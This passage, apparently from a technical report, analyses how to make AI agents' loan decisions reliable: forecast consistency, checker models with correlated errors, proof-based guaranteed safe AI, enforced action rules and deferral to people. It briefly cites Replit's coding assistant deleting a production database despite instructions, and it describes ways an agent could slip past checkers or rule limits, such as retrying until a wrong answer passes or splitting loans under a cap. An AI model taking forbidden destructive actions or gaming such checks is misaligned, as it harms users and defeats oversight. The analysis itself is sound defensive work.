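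Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried to do better by using the reasoning behind each forecast. For every question, a language model wrote related ones, such as questions about the opposite event or a stricter version of it, making groups of about seven. GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast each question separately. A smaller model then read all the forecasts and reasoning in the group and gave new probabilities. The researchers had trained this smaller model on past ForecastBench questions to be accurate, avoid contradictions and stay close to the original forecasts.

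The test used 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions from May to July 2026. The original forecasts for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. The method reduced such violations by 82% to 90%, depending on the rule, and improved the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1375. The web searches relied on date filters, which can let later information through, but the original and revised forecasts used the same search results.

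The next table compares the method with its alternatives. The last column covers the rules that require probabilities to add up to 100%.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No penalty for contradictions in training | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten runs of one question in place of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
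| Plain average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest adjustment that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 asked to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

GPT-5.1 removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. The full method's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the versions without the penalty or the related questions, or from that of the plain average of ten runs (p = 0.21). Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method needs all of its parts to improve both consistency and accuracy. The results suggest that the gain in accuracy came mostly from rereading the reasoning, and that greater consistency added nothing measurable. A lender may still want consistent forecasts, since it can't set a price from two contradictory figures.

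### A second model as checker

Ordinary software has trouble catching many errors in an agent's report, such as the use of a payslip that belongs to the borrower's brother. The lender could ask a second language model to accept or reject each answer. Suppose the agent is wrong in 10% of cases, and the checker misses 20% of the errors and rejects 5% of the right answers. About 2% of the accepted answers would then be wrong. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, the checker might instead miss 70% of the errors, and about 8% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

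| Out of 1,000 cases | Checker misses 20% of errors | Checker misses 70% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 70 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 2.3% | 7.6% |

The worse checker also accepts more answers (92.5% against 87.5%), so a lender that watched only the acceptance rate might think the agent had improved. Someone has to review a sample of accepted answers to learn the real error rate. Yuan and colleagues did this for the model that checked their related questions. They reviewed 50 accepted groups for each of three logical relations and found no mistakes, so the error rate for each relation is below 5.8% by the zero-failure bound.

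A checker can find a misread payslip because the evidence is in the file, but a checker with the same information as Forecaster B can't tell which eight of the 20 flagged loans will default.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models from one leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models from another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

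The pattern seems to hold for newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured errors on RewardBench, where a model judges which of two answers is better. Errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07.

These correlations greatly affect how many of the agent's errors reach a lender. Suppose the agent and the checker are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and the checker accepts an answer when it matches its own. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the checker misses a share $0.1 + 0.9\rho$ of the agent's errors. With independent errors, the checker misses 10% of the agent's errors, and 1.2% of accepted answers are wrong. With the correlation of 0.42, it misses 48%, and 5.3% of accepted answers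 are wrong.

A less accurate checker can therefore be the better choice. If an open-weight checker is wrong 20% of the time but its errors have a correlation of only 0.07 with the agent's, 3.8% of the answers it accepts are wrong. But it also rejects 19% of the right answers, compared with 6% for the stronger checker. The lender would have to measure the correlation on its own files, since RewardBench contains no loan applications.

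Shared mistakes also limit how accurate a panel of models can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote often failed to select the correct answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families provided only as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes on tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

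*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that a majority vote among checkers reduces the share of accepted answers that are wrong if and only if it increases the acceptance rate of right answers relative to that of wrong ones. This assumes that the agent can keep trying until an answer passes. On a set of mathematics problems, moving from one model judge to a majority of nine calls raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, a larger factor, so the extra calls did not help. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight available judges. On difficult science questions, nine calls did help, cutting the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

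A checker's verdicts also give a biased estimate of the agent's error rate. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks mistakes they share as correct, and underrates stronger models, because it sometimes rejects their right answers.

### Retrying until the checker accepts

When the checker rejects an answer, the lender could have the agent try again. Let $a$ be the chance that an attempt is right and accepted, and $s$ the chance that it is accepted at all. Iyengar shows that, if the attempts are independent and equally hard, the chance of ending up with a right answer within $N$ attempts is

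$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

With the better checker above, $a$ is 0.855 and $s$ is 0.875. The agent gives a right answer 85.5% of the time with one attempt and 96.2% of the time with two. More attempts cannot raise the rate above 0.855/0.875, or 97.7%, because the checker accepts a wrong answer the other 2.3% of the time.

Real files differ in difficulty, which makes retrying riskier. Suppose the agent always reads 90 of every 100 files correctly and always misreads the other ten, and each wrong attempt has a fresh 20% chance of passing the checker. After one attempt, 2.3% of accepted answers are wrong, as before. After up to five attempts, 7.0% are wrong. If the agent keeps trying until every file passes, 10% are wrong, the same as without a checker.

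Stroebl and colleagues found this effect in programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed standard tests, then used a larger, hidden set of tests to decide whether those programs were correct. Easy tasks passed within a few attempts, so the later passes came from harder tasks, where wrong programs were more common. When a wrong program was counted as doing four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models with these results shown, even if computing was free. If the harm was large enough, it was best to make no attempts. For mathematical problems, *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) also reports that the share of wrong answers among accepted ones rises with the number of attempts needed. Model judges underestimated this share compared with human experts.

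A better agent makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch. Iyengar found that standard programming tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small older model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A lender that upgrades its agent therefore has to measure again how often its checker accepts wrong predictions.

### Guaranteed agreement with people

Some methods put a statistical bound on how often a model judge disagrees with people. In an earlier method by Jung and colleagues, the judge compares two answers and abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. Past cases with human verdicts determine the threshold. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, extend this to longer lists of answers, where confidence becomes a poor guide. As the list grew from 5 to 20 answers, one judge's confidence thresholds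 put 34% of comparisons in the wrong order, up from 14%. (Random ordering would give about 50%.)

Their method works in two stages. Conformal prediction first produces a shortlist that contains the answer people prefer with probability at least 1 − α. The judge then picks one answer from the shortlist if its lead over the others is large enough, and otherwise abstains. A test on past cases sets the required lead, so that the judge picks the wrong answer from a good shortlist at most a share ε of the time. With confidence 1 − δ, the guarantee is

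$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{judge answers}) \ge (1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)$$

If α and ε are both 5%, the judge agrees with people in at least 90.25% of the cases it answers. This guarantee requires past and new cases to be exchangeable. It also requires the shortlist to be more likely to include the preferred answer when the judge's lead is larger. Otherwise, the judge might answer mostly in cases where the preferred answer is missing from the shortlist. Li and colleagues support this second assumption with experiments but can't prove it.

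The bound counts the human choice as correct by definition, so it guarantees only how often the judge agrees with people. Suppose people are wrong in 10% of the answered cases and the judge agrees with them in 90.25%. The judge could be right in as few as 80.25% of the cases if people are right whenever it disagrees with them, or in almost all of them if it disagrees only when people are wrong.

If the lender calibrated a judge on loan officers' verdicts, the judge would be guaranteed to agree with the officers about which forecast looks best. However, the officers don't know who will default either. The lender could calibrate the judge on actual defaults instead, but would have to wait two years for the results.

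## Can formal proof guarantee what will happen in the world?

A machine-checked proof can cover every input a program could receive, which testing cannot do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the more ambitious step of using proofs to cover the effects an AI system has on its surroundings. If this worked for loans, the lender would have a guarantee about its borrowers as well as its software.

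A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. The program in the previous section was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list. If the only requirement is that every number in the output is positive, a program that turns 2.7 into 2 can pass, and so can one that always returns an empty list. No valid proof can show that either program meets the stronger requirement that the output contain exactly the positive numbers from the input, unchanged.

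### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed safe AI by three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system, or each of its outputs, against the specification. It then produces a proof that the specification holds in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

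The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check a proposed action without knowing how the system arrived at it. An AI can also search for the proof, so the verifier only has to check it, which a program of a few hundred lines can do.

Without a world model, a proof can connect only a system's inputs to its outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs that connect inputs to outcomes, such as whether anyone gets hurt. They grade world models by rigour, from black-box simulators up to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. They also rank verifiers on 11 levels, from ad hoc tests to proofs short enough for a person to read, and consider guarantees strong only at the top three levels.

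Their example closest to outcome prediction is a medical agent that must diagnose diseases precisely, relative to a model of the human body. The example is only a sketch, and nobody has such a model.

### A tank that must not overflow

A water tank is a much easier case. Suppose an AI agent decides when to fill a tank that holds 1,000 litres. A small program sits between the agent and the inlet valve. Once a second it reads a level sensor, and it orders the valve shut whenever the reading is 960 litres or more. The specification is that the level never exceeds 1,000 litres. The world model consists of five assumptions:

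| Assumption | How it could turn out false |
|---|---|
| The sensor is within 5 litres of the true level | The float sticks |
| The pump delivers at most 10 litres a second | Someone fits a bigger pump |
| No other water gets in | Rain enters through a broken lid |
| The valve shuts within 2 seconds of the order | Grit jams it |
| The program runs every second, as written | The computer loses power |

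The proof starts from any moment when the reading is below 960 litres:

1. The true level is below 965 litres, because the sensor is at most 5 litres out.
2. One second later, at the next reading, at most 10 more litres have flowed in, so the level is below 975.
3. If that reading is 960 or more, the program orders the valve shut. At most 20 litres flow in during the next 2 seconds, so the level stays below 995.
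4. The level can't rise again until a reading falls below 960, which leads back to step 1.

The proof doesn't depend on the agent's decisions, so the tank won't overflow even if the agent asks for water all day. But if someone fits a pump that delivers 15 litres a second, the level can reach 965 + 15 + 30 = 1,010 litres. The proof would still be mathematically valid, but it would no longer apply to this tank.

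The proof also depends on the program being able to shut a valve. Proving that the tank never runs dry would require an assumption about the water supply, which the program doesn't control. Similarly, a lender can refuse a loan, but once it has paid out the money, it can't guarantee that the borrower will repay.

### Where the uncertainty goes

Let ε be the highest probability that the world model is inadequate, and let β be the proven limit on failure when it is adequate. In the worst case, an inadequate model always leads to failure, so

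$$P(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon + \beta$$

| ε | β | Highest possible chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 6% |
| 5% | one in a million | 5.0001% |
| 5% | 0 | 5% |
| 1% | one in a million | 1.0001% |

The tank could easily have an ε of 5%. If each of its five assumptions has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 5%. With ε that high, even a perfect proof is hardly better than one that gives a limit of one in a million.

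This limit may be far too pessimistic, because a false assumption doesn't always cause an overflow. If it did so one time in ten, the total would be about 0.5%. But the one-in-ten figure has to come from experience, because the proof provides no evidence for it.

The risk also grows with time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each of $n$ steps, a proven specification holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If the valve closes once a day and is too slow 0.1% of the time, the chance that it closes on time every day for a year is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%.

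The proof lets the engineer replace one hard question, whether the tank will ever overflow, with five easier ones. An engineer can close the valve 3,000 times in a workshop and, if it never closes slowly, claim with 95% confidence that it does so less than 0.1% of the time. Nobody can run a similar repeated test of what a borrower will do over the next two years.

### The critics' case

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object above all to the world model. They argue that proofs apply to symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. They point to the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to check the lander's onboard software, but nobody proved that the lander would touch down safely. By the critics' figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the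 risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%. Makers of driverless cars have also invested heavily in formal methods and still can't prove that a car won't crash.

The harms that worry people most are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an agent that verifies whether the risk from a DNA sequence stays below a set limit. The critics reply that precisely predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

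Even a perfect model would need data about the starting conditions. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The critics expect AI to help much more with finding proofs than with building models and taking measurements, which they consider harder.

Another problem is checking that the proof applies to the actual machine. Someone who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser has to establish that their device is the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes to its circuits. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the system at all.

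Another critic, who works with formal methods and supports their use, complains that the advocates talk about closed, well-understood systems when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about powerful general AI, which works in natural language, when they argue that it is necessary. He doubts that anyone can find limits for such open settings that are both true and narrow enough to be useful. He thinks run-time monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

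### The reply

Defenders answer that a world model can be true without being exact. Suppose nobody knows the exact flow rate of the tank's pump, but everyone agrees that it is less than 15 litres a second. The engineer can put 15 in the model and shut the valve at 940 litres, which keeps the level below 990. This conservative bound reduces the usable capacity by 20 litres. It also reduces the need for data, since the engineer only has to know that the starting level is below a limit.

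The defenders would treat viruses similarly. A checker could test whether any protein in the virus might let it enter a human cell, and reject the sequence if so. This test would be far easier than simulating a patient's body, though no one can yet do it reliably. The checker would also reject some useful gene therapies.

For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a world model that allows a set of possible actions, with a proof that must hold for all of them. The lender could use this approach to prove that it can't lose more than $500,000 of principal on 100 loans of $5,000, whatever the borrowers do. But if the model allows each borrower to repay or default, the only forecast it supports is "repay or default", the same useless answer that conformal prediction often gives.

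Another part of the reply is to use several world models at once. Suppose experts give a 60% weight to a model in which the chance of failure is at most one in a million, 30% to one in which it is at most one in 10,000, and 10% to one in which it is at most 2%. The weighted limit is about 0.2%, nearly all of it from the third model. This reflects the experts' uncertainty better than relying on the favourite model alone. However, the weights cover only the models that someone thought of, so ε is now the chance that all of them are wrong.

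Run-time monitoring is meant to catch that case. A monitor compares what happens with what the world model allows and switches to a simpler backup system if the two disagree. In the tank, two readings taken 5 seconds apart should differ by at most 60 litres, with 50 from the pump and 10 from sensor error. With the bigger pump, they would differ by at least 65, so the monitor would detect the mismatch within 5 seconds of steady filling, long before an empty tank was full. Even a system with a valid proof needs a monitor, because the proof can't check its own assumptions.

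Monitoring works for the tank because the warning comes before the harm and the backup can still shut off the water. In lending, the first sign that the model is wrong may be the missed payments themselves, and the lender can't take back loans it has already made.

The defenders expect AI assistants to draft parts of the models and look for counterexamples, while people audit the result. They would use cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware to tie a proof to a particular machine. Both are plausible for chips and software, but cryptography can't show that a sensor is measuring the right thing.

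Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. Making assumptions explicit is a good reason to write a world model, but it doesn't make ε smaller. They add that an AI that reliably carried out complicated plans would show that accurate world models are possible. But such a model might exist only inside a neural network, where nobody can check it. They also concede that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in modelling human behaviour.

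Even the defenders say the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do, unless the differences average out over a large group. Predicting whether one borrower will repay is such a problem. This narrows the disagreement. The critics are right about forecasts of individual people. For power grids and supply chains, the question is how wide the conservative bounds have to be, which can be settled only by building working systems.

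### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has backed these ideas with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI, whose first director was Dalrymple. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields behind a "gatekeeper" that lets through only verified outputs.

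ARIA has since changed the plan twice. It first cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It let the first-round projects finish. In one of them, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

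Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new programme thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that the programme changed partly because timely international agreement to keep powerful AI behind gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now builds open-source tools that AI agents can use to produce proofs. ARIA doesn't present this as a concession to the critics, but it has moved towards software, where the critics had always accepted that proofs work.

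There is good precedent for proofs in software. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating system core. It was among the components that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers in a US defence programme, including on a crewed helicopter. The difficulty was that the labour of proving grew rapidly with the size of the system.

ARIA hopes that AI can do this work. Its 2026 call for cybersecurity projects offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds verified components, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. As of early December 2026, ARIA had not announced the winners, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. It was also inviting further proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs under stated assumptions. A separate team will attack each finished system, which is a sensible way to look for false assumptions.

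### Verified code written by models

AI models already write code faster than people can check it. Ammann cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. If the model also supplied a proof, a small trusted program could check the code, and no one would have to trust the model.

Companies are starting to sell this kind of help. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) reports that the London start-up Sequent raised $2.2 million for Alan, an AI tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. The investment isn't evidence of how often Alan succeeds, and the ARIA projects have not yet produced public results.

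Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit. For example, a lender could have a model write code to calculate repayments and a proof that the code follows the loan contract's formula for every possible input. Someone at the lender would still have to check that the specification contains the right formula.

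### Rules that block an action

A lender can also limit what an agent does without proving anything about the agent. A separate program checks each action the agent proposes against a list of rules, then either carries it out or blocks it. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, a company blog post, describes Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon for writing such rules. The same request under the same rules always gets the same answer, and software can analyse the rules, for example to check whether any combination would permit a forbidden action.

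An enforced rule is much stronger than an instruction in a prompt. An instruction didn't stop Replit's coding assistant from deleting a production database, but an enforced rule would have, provided the assistant had no other route to the database.

Rules can still have gaps. If the lender forbids the agent to approve any loan above $10,000, the agent can still approve two loans of $9,000 to the same borrower. The lender can close that gap with a limit on each borrower's total debt. But it can't write a rule against approving loans that will default, because the program can't determine in advance which loans those are.

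The table shows how the assumptions grow as a claim moves from the agent's actions to the borrower's future.

| Claim | What has to be true for the guarantee to hold |
|---|---|
| The agent never approves a loan above $10,000 | Every approval passes through a working rule check |
| Instalments never exceed a third of the borrower's recorded income | The same, and the check calculates the share correctly |
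| Instalments never exceed a third of the borrower's actual income | The records are also accurate and up to date |
| The borrower will repay | A world model also correctly predicts the borrower's job, health and choices for two years |

The first two claims are about what the agent does, and they hold however the borrowers behave. The third depends on a fact about the world, but the lender can check it on the day it makes the loan. For the last, the lender has only estimates from past borrowers, and any errors in those estimates would carry over into a proof based on them.

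## When should an agent decide alone, abstain or hand over to a person?

For each loan application, the lender can let the agent decide alone, let it abstain, or pay a loan officer to decide. The best choice depends on what errors and reviews cost, and on how likely the officer is to be right about that loan.

### The cost threshold

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best rule for a pattern-recognition machine that may refuse to answer. In the usual version, each refusal carries a fixed penalty, and the machine should refuse whenever its best answer has a higher expected penalty.

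A loan officer who takes over a case can also be wrong, so the lender has to count that as well. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent is right, $L$ the cost of an error, $c$ the cost of a review and $h$ the probability that the reviewer errs. If the agent decides alone, the expected cost is $(1-p)L$. If it hands the case over, the expected cost is $c + hL$. The agent should therefore decide alone when

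$$(1-p)L < c + hL \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1-h-\frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose an error costs $10,000, a review costs $100 and the officer errs on 3% of loans. The threshold for deciding alone is then 1 − 0.03 − 100/10,000 = 96%. Forecaster B can decide its 80 safer loans alone, because "will repay" is right for 97.5% of them. The other 20 go to the officer, because "will repay" is right for only 60% of them.

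| Policy for the 100 loans | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| The agent decides all of them | $100,000 |
| The officer reviews all of them | $40,000 |
| The agent decides 80 and the officer reviews 20 | $28,000 |

With a perfect reviewer the threshold rises to 99%, so all 100 loans go to review, at a total cost of $10,000.

An officer who errs on only 3% of these loans must have information that B didn't use, perhaps from phoning the employer. If no one can predict better than B from the file alone, an officer who only rereads it will also err on about 40% of the flagged loans. The lender would then pay $100 per review without reducing errors.

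A third option is for the agent to abstain without handing over to a reviewer. If turning an application away without a decision costs $300 in lost business, it is cheaper than a review, which costs $400 including the officer's errors. The agent should still decide the safer loans, because its errors on those cost an average of $250 per loan.

The rule also works when errors have different costs. Suppose a missed default costs $10,000 and a wrongly refused borrower costs $2,000. On a flagged loan, approval then costs $4,000 on average and refusal $1,200, so an agent deciding alone should refuse. A review costs at most $400, so it is still worthwhile, but it might save only $800 compared with refusal, rather than $3,600 compared with approval.

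Other fields have very different thresholds. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, sets the cost of a human review at about 64% of the cost of a missed error. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the system should keep any answer with more than about a 36% chance of being right, even if it is more likely wrong than right.

### Error targets and quotas

Many organisations can't say what a review costs. They may instead set a target error rate and have the agent answer as many cases as it can while meeting that target, or fix the share of cases it answers and minimise its errors. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) covers a related problem, where the limit is how fast someone can process the unanswered cases.

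Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that assigning a loss to refusals, setting an error target and fixing the share of cases answered all lead to the same kind of rule. The system answers when the expected loss is below a threshold, abstains when it is above, and may have to choose at random when it equals the threshold.

An error target therefore implies a price for handing over a case. To meet a 5% target, B had to withhold about 14 of its 20 flagged loans at random. Under the cost rule, that makes sense only if handing over a loan costs $4,000 in total, the same as the expected cost of letting the agent decide it. A lender that pays $400 per handover should hand over all 20.

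### Can the agent apply the rule itself?

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested whether language models hand over cases when the costs justify it. Eight models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved an application (not whether the borrower defaulted) or whether readers called a comment toxic. In most conditions, each model also saw a summary of how accurate a simple statistical rule was for similar cases. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person. The person's decision was correct by definition, so $h$ was zero.

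The researchers estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it would hand over half its cases. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Two models tended to hand over most cases even when the stated accuracy was close to 100%. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold.

Telling the models the costs helped mainly when they also reasoned at length. The next table shows how often two models made the right choice when an error cost four times as much as a review, which gives a threshold of 75%.

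| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, Qwen made the right choice almost every time, including on a type of task it hadn't been trained on. But without the accuracy figure in the prompt, the model invented one, and its score fell to about 84%. The calculation takes one line of ordinary software, so there's little reason to leave it to the agent, but finding a trustworthy value for $p$ is much harder.

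Small errors in $p$ matter when $p$ is close to the threshold. If B understated its accuracy on the safer loans by two percentage points, it would report 95.5% and send all 80 to review, which would cost an extra $12,000. The lender would need about 420 past loans of this kind to estimate B's 2.5% error rate on them to within 1.5 points, the distance from the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class (here, "will repay" and "will default").

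### Learning to defer

Suppose the officer's error rate, so far the same on every loan, is instead 1% on the safer loans and 11% on the flagged ones, which still averages 3%. The threshold for the safer loans is now 98%, so they go to review too. The flagged loans still go to review, with a threshold of 88%. Reviewing a flagged loan is worthwhile only if the officer errs on fewer than 39% of such loans, and reviewing a safer loan only if the officer errs on fewer than 1.5%.

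Systems that learn to defer estimate the reviewer's strengths from data. Let $f(x)$ be the agent's prediction for case $x$, $m(x)$ the reviewer's prediction, and $\ell$ the loss from a wrong one. The rule $r(x)$ is 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if not. As Lin and colleagues explain, training chooses both the predictor and the rule to minimise

$$E\bigl[(1-r(x))\,\ell(f(x),y) + r(x)\,(\ell(m(x),y)+c)\bigr]$$

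The system should hand over a case when the agent's expected loss exceeds the reviewer's by more than $c$. These aren't always the cases where the agent is least sure. Suppose the agent is wrong about 40% of self-employed borrowers and the officer about 38%, while for new graduates the figures are 15% and 3%. With the same costs as before, a review saves $100 for a self-employed borrower and $1,100 for a graduate. A rule based on the agent's confidence would send self-employed borrowers to the officer first.

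Lin and colleagues also describe a result by Mozannar and Sontag, who showed that some common ways of training on confidence can miss the best combination of predictor and rule for handing over, even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag instead treat "hand over" as one more answer the model can learn to give.

The drawback is that the lender needs to know what the officer would have predicted on loans whose outcomes are known, and this data can go out of date as officers leave, improve or get tired. With few such loans, the lender can probably estimate separate error rates for only two or three broad groups.

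### Errors that nobody can undo

An irreversible error usually costs more, which raises $L$ and therefore the threshold, but never above $1-h$. If the officer errs on 3% of loans, the threshold stays below 97% even when an error costs a million dollars, so the agent should still decide the safer loans alone. High stakes are a reason for human review only if the person is better than the agent at that kind of case.

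The timing of the review matters more. Reviewing a flagged loan before the lender pays it out reduces the expected loss from $4,000 to $300. If the lender could recover only a tenth of the money after payment, a review at that point would save at most a tenth as much. Lin and colleagues treat the choice of when to hand over as an optimal-stopping problem, because an agent that waits may learn whether it needs help but may also take an irreversible step in the meantime. It makes sense for the lender to let the agent finish its searches, which do no harm, and to review the loan just before payment.

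*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies optimal stopping within a single run. The agent repeatedly updates its estimate of whether it will be correct, and can stop mid-run and pass the task to a stronger model. This avoids finishing runs that are likely to fail, although the gains depend on how well calibrated the estimate is.

Two runs with the same risk of failure may also need different treatment. A quick question to the borrower might fix one, while in the other the agent has already sent the wrong contract. Lin and colleagues therefore favour estimating how much an intervention would improve the outcome, as well as how likely failure is. They also describe a cruder safeguard, which is to bar the agent in advance from whole classes of irreversible actions.

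### When reviewers are scarce

If the officer has time for only 10 of the 20 flagged loans, each additional review would save $3,600. The lender should have the officer review the 10 loans where a review saves the most, and consider hiring another officer. In the meantime, the lender has to lower the threshold.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out how far the confidence threshold for deciding alone should fall when cases queue for review. In their main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. The reviewers finish a case in 35% of rounds. If cases never had to wait, the threshold would be 75%. By their formula, the waiting penalty keeps it below about 69% even when the queue is empty, and it drops further as the queue grows.

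Saketos and colleagues' system starts with no data on how accurate the language model is at each level of confidence, and it learns only from the cases it hands over. A naive learner that overestimates the model's accuracy at some level after a few reviews can stop sending those cases to the reviewers, and then it gets no data to correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy until there are enough reviews.

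They measured confidence by how many of 20 sampled answers agreed. On medical exam questions, agreement predicted accuracy poorly. Even when all 20 answers agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. On these questions, a system that treated the agreement rate as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of their best method. On mathematics questions, where agreement predicted accuracy better, that system worked about as well as their basic method.

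The experiments assume that each review reveals the truth, which a loan officer's verdict on a future default can't do.

### A budget for wrong actions

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, start from a maximum share of cases on which the system may act wrongly. Three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system takes these steps:

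1. It summarises the debate in two numbers, the average probability of the leading answer and its lead over the runner-up.
2. It finds the $k$ most similar past debates and computes the share $\hat q$ in which the leading answer was right.
3. It subtracts an allowance $b$ for differences between those debates and this one, and another for chance.
4. It acts if the result is at least 1 − α. Otherwise it continues, and after the fourth round it hands the case to a person.

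The lower bound on the probability of being right is

$$\hat q - b - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(12/\delta)}{2k}}$$

where 12 is the number of rounds times the number of group sizes tried (128, 256 and 512), and δ is 3%. The budget is the sum of δ, α and 2% for information lost in the two-number summary. The guarantee requires past and new cases to be exchangeable, and both allowances to be large enough, which the researchers can test but not prove.

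With 512 past debates, the chance allowance is about 7.6 percentage points, so the bound can't exceed about 92.4% even if the leading answer was right every time. That is below the lender's threshold of 96%. By the same formula, the lender would need about 1,900 similar past cases without an error to reach that threshold.

The tests used six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Error if the system always acts | Budget | Cases acted on | Wrong actions, as a share of all cases |
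|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 2.3% |
| BBH | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 4.4% |
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 3.2% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 9.4% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 2.7% |

The system stayed well within every budget, but each budget is larger than the error rate of acting on every case, so a system that always acted would have met them all too. The guarantees in this table are therefore nearly useless, although the actual error rates are good. In a separate run on BBH with a 15% budget, the system acted on 75% of cases and got 99% of them right, but always acting would have met that budget as well.

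A plain confidence threshold, tuned to act on the same share of cases, did about as well as the researchers' method on the four benchmarks where they compared the two. Accuracy differed by at most 1.6 points. The researchers acknowledge this and say their method's advantage is that it derives the operating point from a stated budget. A lender with enough past cases could get a usable guarantee more simply from the risk-control methods described earlier.

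### Reason, search or use an outside estimate

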